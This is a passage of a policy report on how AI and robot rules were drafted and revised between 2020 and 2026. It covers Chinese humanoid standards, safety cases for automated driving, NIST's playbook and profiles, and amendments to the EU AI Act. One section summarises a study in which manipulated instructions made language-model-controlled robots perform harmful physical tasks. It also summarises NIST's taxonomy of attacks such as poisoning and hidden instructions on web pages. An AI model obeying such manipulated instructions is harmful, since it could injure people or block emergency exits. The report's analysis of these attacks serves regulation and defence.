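E Lei, whose organisation led the drafting of the part on motion, told Beijing Daily that a humanoid with fewer than 200 updates a second could barely move. E describes the figures as minimum requirements. An inspector can check them with instruments, and a buyer can use them to compare two robots. However, most of them measure whether a robot can do useful work. Even the speed limit near people does not cover falls. In the calculation above, the head of the stiff body would move at 14 times that limit as it fell.

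In August 2026 China's industry ministry proposed setting at least 100 key standards for the humanoid robot industry by 2028, with room for "dynamic updates", according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The draft defines a humanoid by its human-like form and abilities, its use of AI and its capacity to perform complex tasks autonomously, so its scope differs from ISO's.

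| Machine in a factory | ISO 25785-1 draft | Chinese definition of a humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot with a human shape | Covers it | Covers it |
| Four-legged robot that balances actively | Covers it | Does not cover it |
| Human-like upper body on a stable wheeled base | Probably does not cover it | Probably covers it |

ISO's choice makes more sense for the danger of falling, which does not depend on whether the robot has a face. A human shape matters more for how people feel about a robot, which is the subject of the ministry's next proposal, a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids. The ministry published the draft on 2 December 2026 and allowed one week for comments. *China wants every humanoid robot to have a one-click off switch* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) reports that the draft would require a robot to keep identifying itself as a machine and to get a user's explicit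 consent before intimate contact. It would also require a switch that turns off the robot's emotional mode. The draft includes tamper-proof identity codes, according to *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (Stan, 2026). Turning off an emotional mode poses no physical danger, so a simple switch is better suited to that than to turning off a robot's legs.

### Safety cases for automated driving

Ordinary cars are outside the Machinery Regulation because they have their own approval rules. The first UN regulation on automated driving, adopted in 2020, covered a single function, keeping a car in its lane on motorway-type roads, at first only up to 60 km/h. It contains precise tests. For example, if a slower car cuts in from the next lane and has been visibly moving across for at least 0.72 seconds, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever:

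time to collision > relative speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

If the automated car is 10 m/s faster, the result is 10/12 + 0.35, or about 1.2 seconds. Engineers can check this on a test track. But a driverless taxi in a city encounters too many situations for regulators to write a formula for each.

UN negotiators have since drafted a regulation for automated driving systems in general, which calls for a **safety case** from the manufacturer, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer starts with a general claim, such as "this taxi is acceptably safe in this city", and divides it into smaller claims about detecting pedestrians, handling sensor failures and so on. Each smaller claim needs evidence from tests, simulations or experience on the road. The British Automated Vehicles Act 2024 likewise sets an outcome, safety at least equal to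 that of careful and competent human drivers. The law commissions whose report led to the Act had recommended that developers submit a safety case.

This style of rule works well for new kinds of machine because the developer has to identify the dangers of its own design. The maker of a humanoid robot would have to explain what happens when the battery fails, even if the rule's drafters had not thought of it. But this approach depends on the regulator noticing what the developer's argument leaves out.

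An accident in San Francisco in October 2023 shows how hard it can be to choose a safe response. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked but struck her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over is usually a sensible response to a collision, as cutting the power usually is to a faulty robot arm. A safety case could have contained good evidence that the taxi pulled over correctly and still have missed the possibility that someone was underneath it.

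Regulators also need to judge statistical evidence. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was no more deadly than human drivers:

miles needed = −ln(1 − confidence level) ÷ deaths per mile

A developer would have to drive its self-driving vehicles about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. It cannot drive that far before its first permit, so it has to rely on simulations, track tests and data on less serious crashes. The regulator must then decide whether these are good substitutes, which takes expert staff and access to the developer's data.

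The authority also has to keep checking after launch and be able to withdraw its approval. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks after the accident, partly because it said the company had misrepresented safety information. An authority with too few experts might be better off with a list of numbers like China's, although the list would cover fewer dangers.

### Experiments with language models in control of robots

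Researchers have begun to use language models to control robots, which gives regulators some evidence of what such a safety case would have to address. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, tried to make three systems carry out harmful physical tasks, such as colliding with people or blocking an emergency exit. The systems were a driving model in simulation, a wheeled research vehicle and a robot dog already on sale. With manipulated instructions, the researchers reached a 100% success rate on all three.

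The experiment used few tasks and few models, and the models are now old. Newer ones may resist attacks better. The experiment also measured what a determined attacker can achieve, not how often such robots would cause harm in normal use.

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested ordinary competence instead. Language models controlled a robot vacuum cleaner in an office and attempted the tasks that make up a single errand, delivering butter to someone who had asked for it. They had to find the right package, notice when the person had moved and wait until the person had taken the butter. The best model completed 40% of the tasks on average, while people controlling the same robot completed 95%. The results come from one simple robot in one building, and the gap may be much smaller now because the models date from 2025. The failures still matter for safety, because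 a robot that misjudges its surroundings can drive down a staircase even when nobody is attacking it.

Few of the rules would clearly have required either test. Under the Machinery Regulation, control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". Researchers have published such attacks, so a manufacturer can hardly call them unforeseeable. The regulation does not prescribe a specific test, but a manufacturer would struggle to show compliance without testing. But a user who gives their own robot manipulated instructions may not count as a third party. The manufacturer would then have to consider the attack only as foreseeable misuse, which the regulation limits to "readily predictable human behaviour".

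The robot vacuum cleaner would probably not be subject to these duties, because the regulation excludes most household appliances and leaves them to other product laws. A humanoid sold for housework might raise the same question of classification. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to carry out adversarial testing, but they can do this without connecting the models to a robot.

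The Chinese figures would not have revealed the problem that Robey and colleagues found, because a robot that correctly understood a harmful request and carried it out smoothly could score well on accuracy and movement. Sárosi (2025) found a similar imbalance in research. Of the 121 studies reviewed in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, most concerned physical safety, and fewer addressed cybersecurity and standards.

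A limit outside the language model would help prevent some of the harmful tasks. The forklift's laser scanner would stop it before it hit someone, whatever instructions the model had received. The scanner would not keep the forklift from parking in front of an emergency exit, because nobody would be in the way.

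## How guidance was revised: profiles, playbooks and dated editions, 2022 to 2026

NIST has issued voluntary AI guidance as a playbook, profiles and dated editions over the same few years. A dated list of attacks on machine-learning systems has kept up best, while the Playbook stopped changing after a year and the profiles have come slowly. Voluntary guidance should be easier to keep current than robot standards, which go through years of committee drafts and votes, because an agency can publish a new version whenever it has one ready.

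### The Playbook's audit log

The Playbook suggests actions for each subcategory of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and NIST expected it to change faster than the framework. NIST promised in its *Playbook FAQ* to review and integrate comments "on a semi-annual basis", and wrote that there would be no "final version". It also promises updates "approximately twice per year" on the Playbook's home page.

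NIST's *Playbook Audit Log* has five entries:

| Entry | What NIST changed |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | Released a first draft for comment |
| October 2022 | Added a search function and PDF downloads |
| January 2023 | Revised the guidance on *govern* and *map*, and published the first guidance on *measure* and *manage* |
| March 2023 | Added or adapted suggested actions for 19 subcategories, clarified the explanations for 10, and changed some documentation advice and references |
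| August 2023 | Added search tags, a PDF version and a section of "crosswalks", which match the framework with other standards; changed the formatting |

In the first year, NIST updated its playbook more often than the twice a year it had promised, but the update log ends in August 2023. At the promised rate, there would have been about six more updates by December 2026. The August 2023 update changed only how people find and download the advice. NIST last revised the suggested actions in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out, and no entry in the log mentions generative AI, agents or robots.

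The log may be incomplete. For example, it omits the notice now at the top of the Playbook's pages, in which NIST says it is revising the framework and will update the Playbook afterwards. NIST designed the Playbook to change faster than the framework, but the Playbook's update must now wait for the framework's revision. The FAQ page carries the same notice, yet still describes the framework as a draft due out in January 2023.

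Waiting for a revised framework can't explain the whole gap, because the White House asked for changes to the framework in July 2025, almost two years after the last entry in the log. A likelier cause of the early part of the gap is the Generative AI Profile, which NIST wrote between October 2023 and July 2024. The profile's actions belong to the same subcategories as the Playbook's, so in a sense NIST updated the Playbook in a separate document. A hospital that looks up "valid and reliable" in the Playbook will find advice from March 2023, and has to know about the profile to find the later advice on checking a chatbot's citations.

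NIST calls the framework a "living document" too, but set a much looser timetable for reviewing it. In the 2023 text, NIST expects a review with formal input from the AI community by 2028. It describes a revised version as "in progress" but gives no publication date.

### Three profiles and a missing one

NIST's Roadmap for the framework presents profiles mainly as a way for organisations to share examples of how they apply the framework. A profile might cover one sector, such as lending, or a technology that many sectors use, such as large language models. It might also compare an organisation's current practice with its target. NIST encourages anyone to write one. NIST's own profiles have instead supplied advice on technologies that the framework covers only in general terms.

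| Subject of the profile | Latest known step | Framework it supplements |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | Final version, July 2024 | AI Risk Management Framework |
| Cybersecurity and AI | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 |
| AI in critical infrastructure | Concept note, April 2026 | AI Risk Management Framework |
| Agents | None announced | None |

Only the first is finished, and it is also the only one for which a president set a deadline.

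The cybersecurity profile took another 17 months to reach a preliminary draft. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) covers three areas: protecting AI systems, using AI to defend computer networks, and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST took comments until 30 January 2026. Advice on protecting AI systems helps the warehouse with the purchasing assistant if an attacker tries to hijack the assistant, but it helps less if the assistant orders 400 pallets instead of 40 with no attacker involved.

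The law firm Crowell & Moring writes in its briefing *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* that the draft adds AI priorities to the existing cybersecurity framework and doesn't replace any framework. The firm also thinks regulators and plaintiffs may come to use the draft as a benchmark for whether a company took reasonable care. A voluntary profile could then have some legal effect, though a court would still decide how much.

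The critical infrastructure profile comes closest to covering every output channel. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Concept Note*, list examples of the systems it might cover, and they include:

- diagnostic assistants that make recommendations
- agents that respond to cyberattacks on their own
- autonomous robots and vehicles

For robots and vehicles, they mention redundant safety systems and "deterministic fail-safe controllers". A deterministic controller always responds the same way to the same input, while a language model often does not. The forklift's laser scanner uses much the same idea.

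The concept note is two pages long and describes what the profile will do, so an electricity company can't yet use it to decide which commands an agent may send to a substation. Sheh and Stanley also invite operators to identify existing policies and guidance "that need to be reinterpreted" before they make sense for AI in infrastructure. This is a sensible way to look for duties that don't fit, since operators are likely to notice them before NIST does.

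NIST has no profile for agents. Its AI programme page, last updated on 30 September 2026, mentions a webinar on using an agent to process records of software flaws, but no such profile. Berkeley's profile for agents is the kind of outside work the Roadmap encourages. NIST's own advice on agents is spread across its control overlays, which are still incomplete, and the incident guidance it published with two other agencies in October.

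### What a profile cannot repair

A profile does not change the framework's definitions or outcomes. This has mattered little for NIST's definition of an AI system, because its list of outputs is open-ended. If the list had been closed, the Generative AI Profile could not have extended it, and a reader could have argued that neither the framework nor the profile applied to a system that writes text.

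The outcomes are a bigger limitation. Under subcategory 2.4 of *manage*, an organisation should have ways to override, disengage or deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. That is sound advice for a credit-scoring program, which does no further harm once someone turns it off. But if the warehouse turns off its purchasing assistant, suppliers still have the orders it has already sent. A profile could attach an action to the subcategory, such as agreeing a cancellation period with each supplier, but the outcome would still be about stopping the system. A company that checked itself against the framework alone could meet that outcome with an off switch. NIST would have to revise the framework to make the ability to undo a system's actions a separate outcome.

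Profiles also help only people who know they need one. The warehouse's technicians may not think of connecting to the purchasing software as adopting an agent. Even a well-informed manager would have to combine several documents: the generative AI profile for the emails to suppliers, the cybersecurity profile for hijacking, and perhaps the infrastructure profile for the forklift. The manager could not simply merge the lists, because NIST organized the cybersecurity profile around the outcomes of a different framework.

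A profile can become outdated when the framework it draws on changes. Sheh and Stanley plan to take the new profile's characteristics of trustworthy AI from the framework, which NIST is revising at the same time. If NIST changes those characteristics, it will have to revise the profile too or leave the two documents inconsistent.

Meanwhile NIST has kept adding documents alongside the framework. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft four-stage method for organisations to design their own tests. This could work well for new output channels, since a company that adds a payment tool can design a test for payments without waiting for NIST to write one. Under another programme, "Zero Drafts", NIST collects views on a topic, writes a preliminary standard and hands it to a standards body. The first draft, on public documentation of AI systems, was open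 for comment until 16 September 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). Both projects let NIST respond to new systems while the framework is under revision, but they also give companies more documents to find.

### A taxonomy reissued by year

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems shows how dated editions can work. It classifies attacks, gives them standard names and describes defences. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, released a forerunner as a draft in 2019 but never finalised it. Oprea and Vassilev (2023) started again with a new draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, on 8 March 2023, and NIST published the first finished edition in January 2024.

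By then the taxonomy dealt with generative AI. In its summary of the later 2025 edition, NIST lists three kinds of attack on predictive systems. An evasion attack alters an input so that the model misjudges it, for example with stickers on a road sign. A poisoning attack tampers with the training data or the model. A privacy attack extracts information about the data or the model. Generative systems are open to all of these and to misuse, which means getting around a model's restrictions to make it produce harmful content.

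NIST published the 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* in March, with a restructured part on generative AI and a new index of attacks and defences. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) also included a short section on agents, which they treated as one use of generative models. They explained that an attack on a model becomes more dangerous when the model can use tools, because the attacker may then be able to run code or steal files. They also noted that research on such attacks was at an early stage.

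On 9 November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, which focuses on attacks on agents and has a separate index for them. The comment period runs until 18 December. The index lets people refer to a particular attack precisely. The warehouse could require its software supplier, by contract, to test the assistant against named entries, such as hidden instructions on a web page. If the contract could cite only a general chapter, the two companies might disagree later about what the supplier had agreed to test.

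The taxonomy probably kept up better than the Playbook because its subject is narrower. When researchers publish a new attack, NIST can add it without deciding what makes AI fair or how much risk a company should accept. Oprea and Vassilev also worked on both the 2023 draft and the 2025 edition, which gave the work some continuity. The narrow subject is also the taxonomy's main limit, because it offers little guidance on an agent that makes an expensive mistake when no attacker is involved.

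Dated editions also let readers see when a text is old. Anyone reading the 2025 edition in late 2026 knows to look for a newer one, while a reader of a Playbook page has to find the audit log to see how old the page is. The dates are only a rough guide, though, because NIST labelled the January 2024 edition "2023" and has not kept to one edition a year. The 2025 edition came 14 months after the first, and the next took more than 19 months to reach a draft.

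### How long each document took

To compare these documents, someone has to decide when each output channel became widely available. The table below uses four start dates:

- **Generated content:** 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- **Tool calls, early date:** 12 May 2023, when OpenAI began to give all paying ChatGPT users access to plugins, which connected the chatbot to other companies' services.
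- **Tool calls, late date:** 17 July 2025, when OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out longer tasks in a web browser.
- **Physical movement:** 8 October 2020, when Waymo opened a taxi service with no human drivers to the public in Phoenix, Arizona.

Tool calls have two dates because the plugins mostly handled a user's immediate request, while ChatGPT Agent could work through many steps. The date for physical movement is the weakest of the four, because factories had already used robots for decades and a taxi service in one city is not wide availability in the usual sense. But it is at least a clear date when ordinary people could encounter a self-driving car.

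| Channel | Document | First treatment | Months since the start date | Months since ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content | OECD definition of an AI system | November 2023 | 11 | n/a |
| Generated content | NIST taxonomy of attacks | January 2024 | 13 | n/a |
| Generated content | NIST Generative AI Profile | July 2024 | 20 | n/a |
| Generated content | NIST Playbook | Nothing in the log | n/a | n/a |
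| Tool calls | NIST taxonomy, short section | March 2025 | 22 | 4 months before |
| Tool calls | Singapore's framework for agents | January 2026 | 32 | 6 |
| Tool calls | Berkeley's profile for agents | February 2026 | 33 | 7 |
| Tool calls | China's safety framework 3.0, section on agents | September 2026 | 40 | 14 |
| Tool calls | US guidance on incidents with agents | October 2026 | 41 | 15 |
| Tool calls | NIST taxonomy, draft with an index for agents | November 2026 | 42 | 16 |
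| Physical movement | China's safety framework 1.0, mention of self-driving cars | September 2024 | 47 | n/a |
| Physical movement | NIST concept note on infrastructure | April 2026 | 66 | n/a |

The choice of start date affects how slow governments look more than most differences between documents do. Singapore published a framework for agents more than two and a half years after plugins were released, but only six months after ChatGPT Agent. NIST's taxonomy came 22 months after plugins and four months before ChatGPT Agent. Critics and officials can therefore each pick the date that supports their view of how quickly governments respond.

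Some comparisons hold whichever date one uses. The taxonomy covered generated content before the Generative AI Profile did, and it covered agents before any of the table's other documents on agents. The long lags for physical movement are less significant, because safety standards for industrial robots and UN rules on automated driving already covered much of the danger, so there was less need for a general AI framework to address it quickly.

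The table does not distinguish finished frameworks from two-page concept notes, so an early entry may contain little usable guidance. It also omits organisations that applied the general framework to their agents without waiting for a supplement, which NIST's neutral wording allows.

The table also doesn't show whether anyone followed the guidance, or whether those who did had fewer accidents. Finding out would require comparing organisations that used a document with similar ones that did not. Even then, a simple comparison could overstate the guidance's effect, because careful companies may be both more likely to read guidance and less likely to have accidents. NIST's Roadmap lists measuring the framework's effectiveness as a priority, and NIST plans to use the results in later versions, which would be a better basis for revision than speed alone.

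### Instructions to remove three subjects

Guidance is also revised for reasons other than new technology. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" and climate change from the framework. It presented this as a way to protect free speech. AI agents were already on sale by then, but none of the three subjects concerned tool use or robots.

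The change may take more than deleting a few words. The third category under *govern* covers diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce. It has two subcategories, one on diverse teams and one on who is responsible for overseeing AI systems. For agents, the oversight subcategory is one of the more useful parts of the framework. If NIST removed the whole category, it would have to move that subcategory elsewhere, and any profile or crosswalk that refers to it by number would need correcting. NIST could avoid most of this by renaming the category and rewriting the subcategory on teams.

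Disinformation, one of the three subjects, has become more important because language models can write false news reports cheaply and in large numbers. NIST's Generative AI Profile covers it under "information integrity", and the instruction does not mention the profile. NIST could therefore remove disinformation from the framework and keep it in the profile. This would be workable but confusing, because the profile would cover a risk that the framework no longer mentioned.

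### "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that Trump had argued at the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He had also asked his social media followers to choose between "super" and "superior", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super".

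*Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, describes an order that requires federal agencies to use the term “Super Intelligence” (SI) in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. The old term stays in existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants, and in documents that agencies have already published. The order defines SI the same way a US statute already defines artificial intelligence, so it does not change which systems federal law covers.

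NIST had reworded its AI programme page by the next day, although one heading still referred to "Using AI". NIST's announcement of the November draft of the taxonomy uses "SI" throughout, and the draft has a new series number, SP 2400-102 instead of AI 100-2. A reader who searches for the next edition under the old name and number could miss it, which reduces the benefit of dated editions.

The new name is also confusing. Researchers commonly use "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds people in nearly every field, but in a federal report the term can now refer to a simple credit-scoring program. Wiley warns that federal terminology may drift away from the wording of international standards, state laws and companies' own policies. A company that sells in several countries may need to explain in its documents that the two terms mean the same thing.

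The order left in place the statute's definition of AI, which describes a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for a set of "human-defined objectives". Both phrases match the OECD's 2019 definition, which the OECD has since updated. Because the statute's list of outputs is closed, a lawyer could more easily argue that it excludes a chatbot than under the OECD's current text.

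The order provides a way to change this by directing Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to propose a legal definition of SI, which may include changes to the statutory definition of AI. Stanciuc reports a deadline of 60 days, which ended on 28 November 2026. No proposal appears to have become public by 5 December, and only Congress could write one into the statute. On 29 November, *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026), a brief report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted Trump as saying that the term would become mandatory in the United States. It is unclear whether the requirement would apply to anyone besides the federal agencies that already have to use the term.

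## How laws were revised: delegated acts, reviews, postponements and sunset clauses, 2021 to 2026

An agency such as NIST can rewrite its own voluntary guidance, but changing a law normally takes a vote of the legislature. The EU AI Act is a partial exception because it lets the European Commission amend parts of it. As of early December 2026, however, the only known amendments were those legislators made in a 2026 law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. In the United States, Utah gave its first AI law an expiry date and later extended the law. Colorado postponed a much broader law, then replaced it before it applied.

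### What the Commission can change by itself

Under the EU's treaties, legislators can delegate only changes to the "non-essential elements" of a law. The European Parliament and Council repeat this limit in the Digital Omnibus. The legislature must make basic political choices itself, such as which practices to ban.

| Part of the AI Act | Can the Commission change it by delegated act? | Limits |
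|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | Yes | A new use must belong to one of the eight existing areas and be at least as risky as the uses already listed |
| The eight areas in Annex III | No | Needs new legislation |
| Exemptions for minor tasks | Yes | The change must not reduce the overall level of protection |
| Compute threshold for systemic risk | Yes | The change must reflect the state of the art |
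| Criteria for designating a model as posing systemic risk | Yes | Covers the list in Annex XIII |
| Prohibited practices | No | Needs new legislation |
| Definition of an AI system | No | Needs new legislation |
| High-risk duties, such as human oversight | Mostly no | Since July 2026, the Commission can limit some duties for products if other EU laws protect people equally well |

The Commission could add a new kind of recruitment software to the list, because employment is one of the eight areas, but it could not add the warehouse's purchasing assistant, because no area covers buying goods. It also could not replace the duty of human oversight with a spending limit or a right to cancel. Delegated acts can therefore close some gaps in coverage but can do little about duties that don't fit the systems they apply to.

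To adopt a delegated act, the Commission consults experts from the member states, drafts the act and sends it to the Parliament and the Council. Either can block it within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. They can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts.

The Commission does not seem to have used these powers to amend the Act. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) described the Digital Omnibus as the first formal set of amendments since the Act's adoption, which implies that no delegated act had changed the text before July 2026. None appears to have become public since.

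In an internal document from early 2026, the European Commission postponed work on the criteria for designating models with systemic risk, according to *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Those criteria matter for agents because they include access to tools. In the same document, the Commission made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). The Act requires the Commission to update that threshold when necessary, for example when developers find more efficient training methods, but sets no deadline.

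### What the Commission has to review, and when

Article 112 of the Act contains several review clauses with different dates, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 112*.

| Date | Subject of the review |
|---|---|
| Every year | High-risk uses in Annex III, and the prohibited practices |
| By 2 August 2028, then every four years | Whether to widen the areas in Annex III or add new ones, the transparency rules, and the system of supervision |
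| By 2 August 2028 | Whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources |
| By 2 August 2029, then every four years | The whole Act |
| By 2 August 2031 | Enforcement |

The yearly review covers individual uses but not the areas they belong to, so it might be 2028 before the Commission formally considers an area that would include purchasing agents.

The European Commission published its first yearly assessment on 20 May 2026, more than 21 months after the Act entered into force. Its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) draws on meetings with member states, 547 replies to a public consultation and 3,791 incidents in an OECD database. Almost half of the incidents were outside the Act's scope or already covered by other EU law. About 30% deserved closer analysis, and two thirds of those concerned prohibited practices or something similar.

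Most of the member states that took part saw no need to change the list of prohibited practices, and many thought it too early to change Annex III because the high-risk rules did not yet apply and there was no experience to learn from. About a fifth of the consultation's respondents suggested new high-risk uses or areas. The Commission listed several suggestions for monitoring, including AI companions, debt collection and a wider range of systems in critical infrastructure.

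One member state asked whether self-help therapy chatbots should count as high-risk. The European Commission replied that the most harmful might already be illegal and some might count as medical devices, but most did not match any use in Annex III. None of the annex's eight areas covers health advice, so adding these chatbots would probably take new legislation rather than a delegated act. The Commission decided to collect more evidence.

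The assessment does not discuss AI agents. Its evidence was already old when the Commission published it, because the incidents it covers run only to May 2025 and the public consultation closed on 18 July, one day after OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent. The Commission could have gathered newer evidence in the ten months between the consultation and publication, but an annual review that takes this long will often describe the previous generation of systems.

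The assessment did find one clear gap. The Act did not prohibit AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The existing bans on manipulation did not cover them, because these systems do not manipulate the victim into doing anything. By the time the Commission published this finding, the Parliament and the Council had reached a political agreement on the Digital Omnibus, which bans such systems. *EU AI Omnibus*, a briefing for IT teams, dates that agreement to 7 May. The publication therefore did not start the negotiations, though the review may have informed them.

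### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties were due to start.

| Duty | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
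| Machine-readable marks on content from generative systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |

The Commission had proposed that the duties for Annex III begin six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027. Legislators dropped the condition and kept the final date. Companies now know when they must comply, but the duties will start even if the standards are late again.

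The new ban on sexual images has applied since 2 December 2026. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists it as the ninth prohibited practice, although the law covers it in two separate points, one on intimate images and one on child abuse material.

The wording of the ban on intimate images avoids a problem that the high-risk rules have with general-purpose systems. A provider breaks the ban if its system is intended to produce such material, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The maker of an ordinary image generator therefore can't escape the ban just by leaving nudity out of its advertising. The ban covers "images, videos, audio or similar material", an open list much like the one that kept the American video rental law useful for streaming.

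The Digital Omnibus also added the first mention of agents to the Act. A new Annex XIV lists codes for the kinds of AI that independent testing bodies are qualified to assess. One code is for emerging technologies that no other code covers, "including Agentic AI". This label may be hard to apply, because another code already covers systems based on general-purpose models, and most agents are built on one. The label also adds no new requirements for agents. The employer that used an office agent for hiring would not need a testing body, since among the Annex III uses only biometric systems currently involve one. The Commission can change the codes by delegated act, so this small, technology-specific list should be easy to update.

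Another amendment made the AI Office the only supervisor for most systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. OpenAI's own agent would generally come under the AI Office, while an agent that HubSpot builds on OpenAI's model would come under a national authority, even if both agents can do the same things.

### Whether the delay helps

The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late technical standards and to the many member states that had not set up enforcement authorities. Without a standard, the supplier of a hiring agent would have to work out for itself how much to log and how to show that a person can oversee the system, and different suppliers and national authorities might reach different answers. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the extra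 time, though they still had to tell customers about chatbots from August 2026.

The delay also means the duties will apply long after the systems legislators had in mind came into use. The Commission proposed the rules for hiring software in April 2021, when a typical product ranked applicants for a recruiter. Those rules will apply six years and eight months later. Under the original date, companies could have used ChatGPT Agent in hiring for about a year before any high-risk duties applied, but the delay extends that to more than two years.

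Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only bought time. Raposo mainly objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and so is not arguing for the duties to start sooner. But people who want stricter rules could also criticize legislators for leaving the duties of accuracy and human oversight almost unchanged when they could have amended any part of the Act.

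Both readings can be right, since they concern different problems. More time helps a company that can't comply because the instructions are missing, but it helps an overseer who can't review an agent's actions fast enough only if the standards bodies use it to write better standards for agents. They were aiming to finish by the end of 2026, which left little time for that.

A grace period makes the start date more important. A provider that sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin can keep selling the same type and model without meeting those duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. For example, a firm that launches a CV-ranking program in November 2027 could still sell it in 2030 without a conformity assessment. A version for public authorities would have to comply by August 2030.

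This rule can be hard to apply to new output channels. If the firm redesigned its program to interview applicants and reject them by email, that would probably be a significant change, and the duties would apply. It is less clear whether they would apply if a customer connected the program to its own email system, because the program could then do more even though the firm hadn't changed its design. The rule can also be hard to apply to online software, because a provider may update it every week and no single update may look significant.

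### What happens when an expiry date arrives

A sunset clause, unlike a review clause, forces a law's supporters to win another vote. The Commission's power to adopt delegated acts is a mixture of the two. It lasts five years and then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end. The first period ends in August 2029. The word "interim" in the title of China's generative AI measures does not set an expiry date.

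Most of the evidence on sunset clauses comes from outside AI. In 1976, Colorado passed a law that would close certain agencies unless the legislature renewed them, and 35 other American states had passed similar laws by 1981. Legislatures closed some boards, mostly small ones, and changed the rules for others, but renewed many with little change. About a third of the states later repealed or suspended their programmes, partly because the reviews took so much staff time.

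Congress set 16 of the USA PATRIOT Act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent and gave the other two, on wiretaps that follow a suspect between phones and on access to business records, a new expiry date. It then renewed those two several times with few changes. In 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed that the government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, Congress ended that programme as a condition of renewal. Both provisions lapsed in March 2020, when Congress failed to agree on another extension.

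In this case the expiry date meant that the government needed its critics' votes, but it led to a serious change only when new information was available. This partly supports Ohm's view that fixed dates often come at the wrong time. It also suggests that a sunset clause works better alongside a duty to collect evidence, since legislators who have learned nothing new have little reason to do more than change the date. Too few AI laws have expiry dates to test this directly.

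### Utah's extension

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect on 1 May 2024 and was due to expire in May 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*, the act required members of regulated professions, such as accountants, psychologists and nurses, to disclose when people were interacting with generative AI.

The law names generative AI, and the duty fits a chatbot well but would fit some agents less well. An accountant's agent that answered a client's emails would trigger the duty, but one that prepared and filed the client's tax return without any conversation might not.

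The legislature revised the law in early 2025, before its first year was over. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025) only extended the repeal date to 1 July 2027. A second bill in the same session narrowed the disclosure duty. Professionals now have to volunteer the information only in higher-risk interactions, such as when the AI collects sensitive data and gives advice on important personal decisions. The bill also created a safe harbour for companies that make certain disclosures.

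The second bill also put the disclosure duties and penalties in a new Chapter 75 of Utah's commercial code. The repeal clause in the Utah Legislature's *Repeal dates* (2025) names only Chapter 72, which covers the state's AI policy office and its programme for companies that want to test AI products. Under that text, the office will close in July 2027 unless legislators act, but the disclosure duties will continue. Summaries that give 2027 as the expiry date for all of Utah's AI rules are therefore probably wrong.

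A third law from 2025 regulates mental health chatbots. It is in yet another chapter, which the repeal clause does not name either. The law's definition of these chatbots excludes software that gives only scripted answers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025).

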